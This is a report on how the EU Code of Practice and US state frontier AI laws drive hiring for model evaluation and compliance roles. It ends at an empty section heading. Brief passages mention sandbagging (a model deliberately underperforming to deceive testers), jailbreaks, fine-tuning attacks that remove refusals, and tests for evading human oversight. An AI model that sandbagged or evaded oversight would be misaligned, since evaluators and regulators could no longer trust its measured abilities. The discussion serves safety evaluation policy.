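# How mandatory frontier AI rules create demand for compliance-oriented evaluation staff

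## Background: frontier AI rules, model evaluations and compliance work

Frontier AI rules are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to look for ways a model could contribute to severe harm, to act on what they find, and to keep public authorities informed. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. Four such laws cover the large American developers: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU duties have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

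To comply with these laws, developers need people to test models, write up the tests, file reports on time and be able to show an inspector that they did all of this. Some of that work is research that developers were already paying for before any law covered it, and some looks more like the work of a bank's compliance department. It is hard to establish how many people companies have hired because of the rules, since employers rarely publish headcounts.

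### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. The US state laws set numerical thresholds for severe harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The EU sets no such threshold and adds harmful manipulation to the list of dangers.

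In a test of hacking ability, for example, the evaluator builds a small network of computers, cut off from the internet, and puts a secret file on one of them. The model gets a command line and an instruction to retrieve the file. The evaluator records how far the model gets over many attempts and compares the result with a threshold the developer set beforehand. If the model exceeds the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards before release or hold the model back.

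Running such a test properly takes a fair amount of work. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has issued guidance on automated evaluations, which are tests graded by software. The guidance covers several steps, most of them engineering: choosing an evaluation that fits the objective, designing a protocol, experimenting with elicitation, writing the code, running it, tracking the results and debugging.

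Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full ability in a test, so that the result does not understate it. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, lists the methods that the EU's guidance gives as examples. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools, train it a little further on the task, or allow it more computation while it answers. They can also add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, act and check its own work in a loop.

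These choices can change an evaluation's conclusion. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five. A tester who allows one attempt will measure a success rate of 20%, while one who allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works will measure about 67% (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). The higher figure applies to an attacker who can retry freely. Under the EU guidance, developers should therefore match their elicitation to what potential misusers could do.

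### Frameworks and system cards

Developers record this work in two main documents. A frontier framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks, and sets out in advance which test results it would consider dangerous and how it would respond. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities, safeguards and test results.

Frontier AI frameworks began as voluntary documents. From 2023, developers ran dangerous capability evaluations under their own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, drawn up for a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In the findings that open its bill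 amending the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate (2026) acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks as an industry best practice, but said that not all developers gave consistent or sufficient information.

The laws therefore applied to companies that already employed evaluators, and a developer may have run a test in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the law. The documents the laws require also overlap with those developers already produced. US state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and the New York and Illinois texts both accept a system card that contains the required information. The EU's equivalent is the Model Report, a safety and security report that goes to the regulator. The public may see only a summary.

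### The four regimes

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 details one accepted way to meet such duties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in a comparison of the four regimes updated in July 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies whether or not they signed.

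| Regime | Who carries the main duties | Dates | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category presumed to apply above 10^25 training operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Model evaluations; under the Code, a framework and a Model Report for the AI Office; reports of serious incidents |
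| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers: a model above 10^26 training operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Published framework; transparency report at release; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a more detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with a state office |
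| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement and an annual independent audit |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total number of operations is a rough proxy for a model's capability. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test, so it covers more models. It is also more flexible, because the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. Under the US laws, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has some duties, including incident reporting, but not the heavier ones.

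Developers had to comply with the EU rules from August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office had no power to punish them. During that year it held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers supplied information and discussed how to improve their risk assessments. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, require access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

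The American dates are less certain. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House wants Congress to override them with a single national framework. A developer might reasonably hesitate to hire a permanent team to meet a state requirement that could disappear, although a federal replacement could well require similar documents.

### Three lines of risk management

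Companies in regulated industries often divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, called lines. In a bank, the first line is the loan officers, who decide who gets a loan. They take the risk and are the first people who should control it. The second line is the credit risk and compliance departments, which set lending limits, give advice, and check that loans stay within those limits and the law. They do not sell loans and should not earn a bonus when lending grows. The third line is the internal auditors, who report to the board and examine whether the first two lines followed the bank's procedures.

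At an AI developer, the first line consists of the teams that train models and turn them into products. Second-line staff check and support risk management without building or selling anything. The third line audits both. An outside auditor, such as Illinois will require, is not part of any line because the lines cover only a company's own employees.

The Code of Practice comes close to this scheme. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for the oversight, ownership, support, monitoring and assurance of systemic risk, and to give the people responsible enough money, staff and information. Ownership of a risk corresponds roughly to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third. Evaluators are harder to place because they often work in the research organisation, alongside the people who train the model, and depend on them for access to it. But their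 results can delay a release, which is in effect a second-line function.

### Compliance roles and research evaluation roles

A compliance role is a job whose main product is evidence that the company met a legal duty, while a research evaluation role mainly produces new knowledge of what models can or will do, or better ways to measure it.

Researchers and compliance officers ask different questions about the hacking test. A researcher asks whether the network is still hard enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, whether better scaffolding would raise the score, and whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. A compliance officer asks whether the team ran the test before release, on the version the company shipped, and with the method committed to in the framework. The officer also asks whether somebody can find the logs if the AI Office requests them next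 year.

Many jobs mix evaluation and compliance work. The engineer who designed a test is often the only person able to write the Model Report's description of it, and a compliance officer who doesn't understand the method will struggle to vouch for the result. Job titles are a poor guide to the balance between the two. The duties listed in a job advertisement are a better guide, but they describe the work the employer planned, which may differ from what the person hired actually does.

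### Four ways a rule can lead to hiring

A rule can lead to hiring by setting a staffing standard, requiring a dated document, requiring an outside service, or creating a regulator that needs staff. But a legal duty does not necessarily create a job, because the developer can give the work to existing employees, pay a law firm, or automate part of it. An advertisement does not prove that someone was hired either, because employers withdraw some posts and fail to fill others. Legal requirements, advertised posts and filled posts therefore each need their own evidence.

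A staffing standard creates demand most directly, because the rule itself describes the people or resources the work must have. Under the Code of Practice, evaluation teams should have adequate staff, engineering support and computing power, and enough time with the model before release. METR (2025) has published a template framework for companies that want to follow the Code, with headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources. However, this type of standard sets no headcount, and a developer with a large team may already meet it.

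Reporting deadlines create compliance work. Large frontier developers must have a transparency report ready when they release a model, and they must send California a summary of the risks from internal use every three months unless they agree on another schedule. Incident reports are due within hours or days. Someone has to be responsible for each deadline, collect the facts from the technical teams and approve the text. This may be a small part of one person's job at a company that releases one model a year, but it could occupy a team at a company that releases a model every few weeks and answers to several authorities.

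Rules that require an outside service create jobs at organisations other than the developer. An independent external evaluator, which signatories to the Code are expected to engage in many cases, tests the model. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed required procedures, not whether the model is safe. Illinois is the only state so far to have enacted a mandatory audit. Its auditors will still need some technical depth, because the statute requires experience employing or contracting with people who have expertise in frontier model safety.

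Finally, regulators need staff to enforce the rules. The technology journalist Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that in September 2026 New York announced the first full-time hire for its new AI oversight office, a lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. These numbers are small, but they count people in post, a figure most developers do not disclose. Regulators also create work for the companies they supervise, which need staff to answer requests for information.

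## The EU Code of Practice: who must evaluate a model, and with what resources

### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify what makes an evaluation good or who should carry it out. The Code of Practice supplies those details in its Safety and Security chapter, which breaks the article's duties into ten commitments. Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations, and Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests, the testers and their resources. Alexander Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter, reproduces the full text in an unofficial web edition, *Code of Practice* (2025).

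The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the 21 probably have no model advanced enough for that chapter to matter to them, since its chairs and vice-chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier. The number of employers who need evaluation staff to meet these duties therefore depends partly on which models the Commission decides to cover.

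According to the European Commission, following the Code involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. However, under the Code's own statement of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Meta, which declined to sign the Code, has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI or Google, but the Commission has to assess whether its alternative means of compliance are adequate. (xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright, the two chapters it did not sign.) Meta can choose its own testing methods, and the Code's clauses on qualifications, testing time and outside evaluators do not bind it. It still needs people who can do adversarial testing, because the Act itself requires it. It probably also needs more legal and technical writing than a signatory does, because it has to argue that its methods are adequate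 without relying on the Code.

### What a good evaluation requires

Under Measure 3.2, signatories must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each systemic risk they identify. Four risks always count as systemic: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Signatories must also look for others. The evaluations should cover what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and setting allow it to do, and the resulting effects.

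The Code's glossary defines best practice as what providers generally accept as the best available method, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. A developer that copies its competitors' tests could therefore fall short of the state of the art. A less advanced method is acceptable only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The developer needs someone on staff who follows the research closely enough to know when a method has gone out of date.

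The full standard applies before a developer puts a model on the market, and again when later changes are large enough to require an updated Model Report. Between these points, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet Appendix 3. Repeating them takes little labour once an engineer has built them, so the labour-intensive work is concentrated around major releases.

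Before designing a test, a developer has to gather model-independent information about the risk. The Code's examples include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. For cyber risk, this work calls for a threat analyst who knows which groups attack which targets and where those attackers get stuck.

The evaluation methods listed in the Code include question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, red-teaming (having people attack the model or try to misuse it) and several more specialised designs. In a human uplift study, for instance, researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how well they perform a task related to the risk. This requires someone who can run experiments on human subjects. In a study of model organisms, researchers train a model to have a dangerous trait so that they can examine it, which requires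 machine learning research skills.

Signatories must also allow open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model for unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities, because a fixed list of tasks only reveals problems its designer thought of. This work calls for the skill of an experienced red-teamer, who notices an odd response and follows it up. That skill is hard to write down as a procedure, so the work is hard to delegate to a junior employee with a checklist.

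A result has **internal validity** if it is accurate for the test as run. The Code's examples of how to show this are large enough samples, statistical significance, control of confounding variables, repeated runs under different conditions, inspection of what the model did, and keeping test questions out of the training data.

This takes statistical skill because results from small samples are imprecise. Suppose a model breaks into the test network in 2 of 10 attempts. The measured success rate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. If the developer's danger threshold is 40%, the test cannot establish whether the model is above or below it. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to roughly 13% to 29%, and the developer can reasonably say that the model is below the threshold in this test.

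A result has **external validity** if it is also a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A small network without defenders is easier to attack than a bank, while a test that cuts the model off from the internet may make some attacks harder than in reality. The Code suggests documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied the environments are. A statistician cannot do this without help from someone who has worked on real networks or, if the risk is biological, in a laboratory.

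**Reproducibility** means that another team with the same data, code and computing set-up should get consistent results. A developer can show this through peer review, a repeat by an independent party, or securely giving the AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation. The main skill is careful software engineering, with version control and complete logs. This is the test-quality requirement closest to ordinary compliance work, because a regulator can inspect a test using the same records a researcher needs to repeat it.

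**Elicitation.** Testers have to match both what potential misusers could do and how customers will use the model, including with similar tools and scaffolding. They also have to reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). This takes engineers who can fine-tune a large model and build agents around it, skills that product teams at AI companies also want.

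If a developer's case for release rests on safeguards, such as filters that block requests for malware, the evaluation has to cover those safeguards too. Testers must check whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken in future. The Code mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals, and attacks that remove those refusals through further training. The more the release decision depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the testing should be. This testing will probably take up more of evaluators' work as models become too capable for developers to argue that they are harmless without safeguards.

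### Qualifications, access and time

Appendix 3.4 is about the evaluation team itself. The team as a whole has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, and the Code gives three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
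- three years' work experience in a directly relevant field or, if the field is very new, equivalent experience from study or from work with directly transferable knowledge.

These are alternatives, and none is compulsory. A penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their own systems) with three years of experience and no degree would satisfy the third. So might a recent graduate who studied loss of control, a field so new that few people have worked in it for three years. The list includes no licence, examination, professional body, or legal or compliance qualification. It describes a research team, so a developer could not meet it by moving a few people from its privacy or audit department, although they could still keep the records.

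The appendix also covers what the team needs from its employer. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer), its internal activations, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers often call this version a helpful-only model because it answers requests the public version would refuse. Evaluators should also get the information they need, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. This access creates a security risk, because a stolen helpful-only model would be dangerous. The developer therefore has to protect the evaluations.

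The evaluation team also needs enough time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a developer that allowed one week would have to explain why that was enough.

The time allowance probably affects staffing more than the qualifications do. A single team that spent 20 business days on each of the four specified risks in turn would need 80 business days, or 16 weeks. Few developers would want to hold back a finished model for that long. They can start earlier, on versions still in training, or they can run four teams in parallel, which requires more people at once even if the total work is unchanged.

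Finally, the team should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, along with "adequate staffing" and engineering support. The engineering support is meant to catch software bugs and unnoticed refusals, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Somebody has to read through the results to find them.

The Code sets no headcount, so the developer first decides how many people are adequate, and the AI Office can challenge that number. A company with two overworked evaluators would struggle to defend its number. The clause is therefore most likely to have caused hiring at developers with weak teams, but it is little evidence of how many people any developer hired.

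### Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the internal tests.

An independent evaluator may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free of its control in reaching conclusions. This definition does not ban payment, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably struggle to meet it, so the definition favours organisations with several clients or grant funding. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, proper information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. They should get the same kind of access, time and resources as an internal team, and the developer may not store or analyse their test runs without their express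 permission.

There are two exemptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model which has already been through the full process, or which was on the market before the Code's publication. Three conditions apply:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk.
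3. The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify for the exemption, but a new flagship model generally could not, because developers release flagship models when they score higher. To claim the exemption, someone still has to run the benchmarks and document the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped.

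The second exemption applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. It must then treat the missing outside test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The demand for outside evaluators therefore depends on their supply. If the few qualified organisations are busy, a developer can release its model without them and still follow the Code.

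Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe" exemption applies too. The developer must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Because the measure requires access but not payment, it may produce more work for academics and nonprofits than paid jobs. However, someone at the developer still has to assess applications, set up secure access and handle the findings.

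### Public benchmarks and tests built since

A cheaper way to comply might be to run public benchmarks, which would take a couple of engineers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how far this would go toward compliance. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, chose five of them, and added *Humanity's Last Exam*, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

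The researchers then sorted the questions by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as making things up. Human experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers used that model to label the whole collection, and one question could count towards several categories.

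| Category in the Code | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Using tools | 191 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
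| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The larger numbers overstate what the benchmarks cover. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of the hallucination questions are exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, where any wrong factual answer counted as a hallucination. Most of the questions classed as testing several kinds of media only describe an image in words. The study's summary by risk gives harmful manipulation 88.2% coverage, but only because it treats hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. The 642 questions that test manipulation directly are about 0.3% of the total.

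The study's zeros show that the general benchmarks developers most often reported could not stand in for tests of cyberattacks or loss of control, which is unsurprising because those benchmarks are collections of written questions. Such tests may still have existed in 2025, because the study left out coding benchmarks and the specialised, often confidential tests that outside organisations run for developers. Its own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests of this kind from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The study also used a list of 13 capabilities, whereas the final Code has 14, including capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. A developer has to build or buy specialised tests, and both take skilled people.

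Prandi and colleagues recommended interactive test environments, including a closed setting for offensive cyber skills and a set of tests for autonomy. The Commission has since begun paying for such work for its own use. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender on technical assistance for AI safety has six lots. Five cover CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. Contractors hold workshops to model each risk, build new evaluation tools, adapt existing public ones, write a reporting template and brief the AI Office on new developments. They can also do red-teaming and uplift studies on request. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents.

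Sources differ slightly on the tender's value. The EU AI Act Newsletter put it at €9.08 million when the AI Office first announced it, while a copy of the July 2025 notice on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), estimates it at €9.33 million. The figure may have been revised before launch. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong that encouraged safety organisations to bid, broke down the earlier figure, including €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million each for CBRN and loss of control.

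At least two groups of contractors have announced that they won lots. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the three-year CBRN work in the first lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI also has a subcontract for red-teaming in the fourth lot, on harmful manipulation. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, leads the fifth lot, on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and the project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

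The €9.33 million would not fund a large workforce. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, and the contracts last three years, it would pay for about 21 full-time people, and fewer once the contractors have bought computing power. On the same assumptions, the €1.8 million for CBRN would pay for four people across six organisations, and some of them were probably already employed there. SecureBio (2026) described the award as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

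Still, 21 people would be a sizeable addition to the 36 whom Stan counted in the EU's evaluation unit. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100, and recommended higher pay, faster recruitment and a team of headhunters. The EU AI Office (2026) advertised for contract staff in Brussels last summer, with a deadline of 8 September. The new test tools will be private to the Commission, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from judging how much of the gap the tools close.

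### An example: testing one model for cyber risk

Any estimate of the staff a developer needs involves guesswork. In the example in the table below, the duties come from the Code, but the division into roles and all the time figures are assumptions.

The developer in the example is a signatory with a new flagship model that scores higher than its predecessors, so the "similarly safe" exemption does not apply. It already has test networks it can adapt, and it follows the Code's example of 20 business days.

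| Role | Work for this model | Part of the Code | Assumed person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat analyst | Describes likely attackers and what the tests should cover | Measures 3.1 and 3.2 | 10 |
| Two offensive security specialists | Adapt the networks, explore the model freely, read through its attempts | Measure 3.2; external validity | 40 |
| Elicitation engineer | Builds scaffolding and tools, fine-tunes the model, looks for sandbagging | Appendix 3.2 | 20 |
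| Infrastructure engineer | Runs and debugs the tests, keeps code and logs | Reproducibility; Appendix 3.4 | 20 |
| Statistician | Sets the number of runs, calculates uncertainty, checks for leaked test data | Internal validity | 10 |
| Safeguards tester | Tries jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks | Appendix 3.3 | 20 |
| External evaluation manager | Finds an outside evaluator, agrees terms, arranges secure access | Appendix 3.5 | 10 |
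| Compliance writer | Keeps the evidence, records reasons for choices, drafts the cyber part of the Model Report | Commitments 7 and 10 | 10 |

The total is 140 person-days divided among nine people, equivalent to seven people working full-time for four weeks. The last two roles, which are the closest to compliance work, account for 20 of those days, or about 14%. The total doesn't include the outside evaluator's own staff.

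The total depends heavily on these assumptions. A developer that had to build its test networks from scratch would need far more time from security specialists and engineers. Coding agents could reduce the engineering time, but someone would still have to check their work. One person could also fill several roles, and a statistician or infrastructure engineer could serve all four risk areas. If the risk areas shared no staff, testing for four risks of similar difficulty would take 560 person-days, or 28 people working full-time for the same four weeks.

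At 220 working days a year, 140 person-days is less than two-thirds of one person's annual work. Even four flagship releases a year would require only about two and a half full-time jobs in cyber evaluation, but each release would need the equivalent of seven people at once. A developer that wanted to avoid idle staff would have good reason to hire researchers who build new tests between releases and to borrow engineers from other teams when a model is nearly ready.

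## The EU Code of Practice: reports, named responsibilities and incident files

After a developer tests a model, the Code requires it to explain the results to the AI Office, name the people responsible for the risks, and keep records for years. Much of this work is writing, record-keeping and project management, although evaluators have to supply many of the facts.

### The Model Documentation Form

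The Code's Transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose models, including those that pose no systemic risk. Providers can use its Model Documentation Form to record the technical information that Article 53 of the AI Act requires, or they can record it in another format. Annex XI of the Act lists the main items, including the model's architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Free and open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

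The form shows which items the AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers (companies that build products on the model) may see. According to Zacherl's edition of the Code, authorities see their items only when the AI Office requests them and states the legal basis and purpose of the request. Downstream providers can ask the developer directly, and it normally has 14 days to answer. The developer must publish contact details for these requests, check the documentation for quality, and keep old versions for 10 years after the model's release.

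This work needs little evaluation skill. The engineers who trained the model know the facts, and a technical writer or programme manager can collect them and keep them current. A lawyer may be needed when a customer asks for something the company regards as a trade secret. The form affects more employers than the rest of the Code's documentation, since most signatories have no model with systemic risk, but it probably creates little work for each.

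### The Model Report

Signatories that do have such a model must submit a much longer document, the Model Report, to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, sets out what the report must contain.

In the report, the developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, and how it decided to proceed. For cyber risk, a developer might argue that its model failed the hardest network tests and that filters catch most requests for malware. It would then have to name what could undermine this argument, such as a new jailbreak or better scaffolding. An evaluator needs to help write this part, because the argument depends on how strongly each test result supports it. A lawyer should read it too, since the AI Office can later compare events with the conditions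 the company named.

The report must also include all evaluation results that help explain the risks. For each evaluation, the developer describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compares the scores with those of other versions of the model and, where possible, of humans. The developer must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when safeguards are in place, and describe the access and resources the evaluation teams had, so the AI Office can see whether a team had too little time or computing power.

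The developer must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Random selection stops the developer from showing only its best runs. In a test of an AI agent, a sample may be a trajectory, the record of every step the model took.

Five samples are enough to expose a common fault but not a rare one. If a software bug spoiled half of all runs, five independent samples would include at least one spoiled run about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97). If the bug spoiled one run in 20, that figure would drop to about 23% (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23). The AI Office can therefore ask for more samples, and the developer must add any other trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

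The sampling rule creates more work than it seems to. A report that covered 30 evaluations would need at least 150 samples, and an engineer would need to have kept every run, because nobody can draw a random sample from an incomplete log. Some samples will be sensitive, such as outputs that contain usable instructions for a weapon. The developer can't delete those passages, because the AI Office gets the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Someone with expertise in the risk has to spot such material, and someone else has to arrange a secure way to send it.

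The developer also supplies any available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used no external evaluator, it must show which exemption applied. The outside parties control the publication of their findings, and the developer does not have to endorse them.

Other parts of the report describe the safeguards and their limits, the security measures, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company must also report discoveries that could materially change the risks, such as a new way to improve models' capabilities or a change that makes a model's chain of thought harder for people to read. Only a researcher is likely to recognise the importance of such discoveries. Some of them will be among the company's most valuable secrets, so researchers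 and lawyers will probably have to agree on how to describe them.

### Delivery and updates

A company must give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, but it must still provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any discoveries that change the risks. The extension gives the company more time to write up its evaluations, but the company must already have its case for release ready.

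A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, further training, access to new tools, or better evaluation methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the developer triggers the update by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

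Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model has not changed, if it counts as similarly safe to a reference model, or if a more capable model will follow in less than a month. Each update must rest on a full risk assessment, although the developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The update includes a changelog and must reach the AI Office within five business days of the developer's internal approval.

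The six-month deadline will rarely matter for a developer that replaces its best model every few months, but a slower developer that keeps adjusting one model has a recurring task even in a year without a new release. In both cases, someone has to do the typical programme manager's work of watching for changes that trigger an update and stopping product teams from releasing them before the paperwork is ready.

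### Four responsibilities and the posts that carry them

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. A company that follows the arrangement in the table below is presumed to comply. It can use a different arrangement, but would then have to show that it is suitable.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested post |
|---|---|---|
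| Oversight | Overseeing the company's whole process for managing systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives whose work may create the risk, such as the Head of Research or Head of Product, with operational managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage the risks, checking how others manage them, and conducting risk assessments | An executive such as a Chief Risk Officer or a Vice President for the company's safety framework |
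| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A Chief Audit Executive or Head of Internal Audit, with internal audit staff and outside help as appropriate |

The executive in charge of support and monitoring may not also run research, product development or any other core activity that could create systemic risk. A head of research who wants to release a model has a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably, and a separate risk executive can challenge that reading.

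This arrangement makes the risk executive responsible for conducting risk assessments, which is awkward for evaluators who work in the research organisation. A strict reading suggests that people whose tests determine whether a model is released should report to the risk executive. A looser reading would let them stay in research, as long as the risk executive controls the assessment that uses their results.

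The arrangement could create jobs for a risk executive and a head of internal audit, with some staff for each, at a company that had neither post. It may also create no jobs, because the company can give oversight to its existing directors and ownership to the executives who already run research and products. A general counsel or head of security could take on support and monitoring. Small and mid-sized companies get a simpler version, in which a single board member can take on most of the oversight. A signatory has to describe the arrangement in its framework, so the AI Office can see how the company has divided the responsibilities, but not whether it hired anyone new.

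Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to those who hold these responsibilities. It covers risk managers and auditors as well as evaluators, while the staffing clause for evaluation teams covers only evaluators. Neither provision sets a headcount. A board would probably want a staffing plan and a record of its decision to show that it had considered the allocation, and someone would have to prepare both.

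Measure 8.3 adds a duty to promote a healthy risk culture, which is mostly work for a human resources department. Signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that staff use, and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy.

### What goes into an incident file

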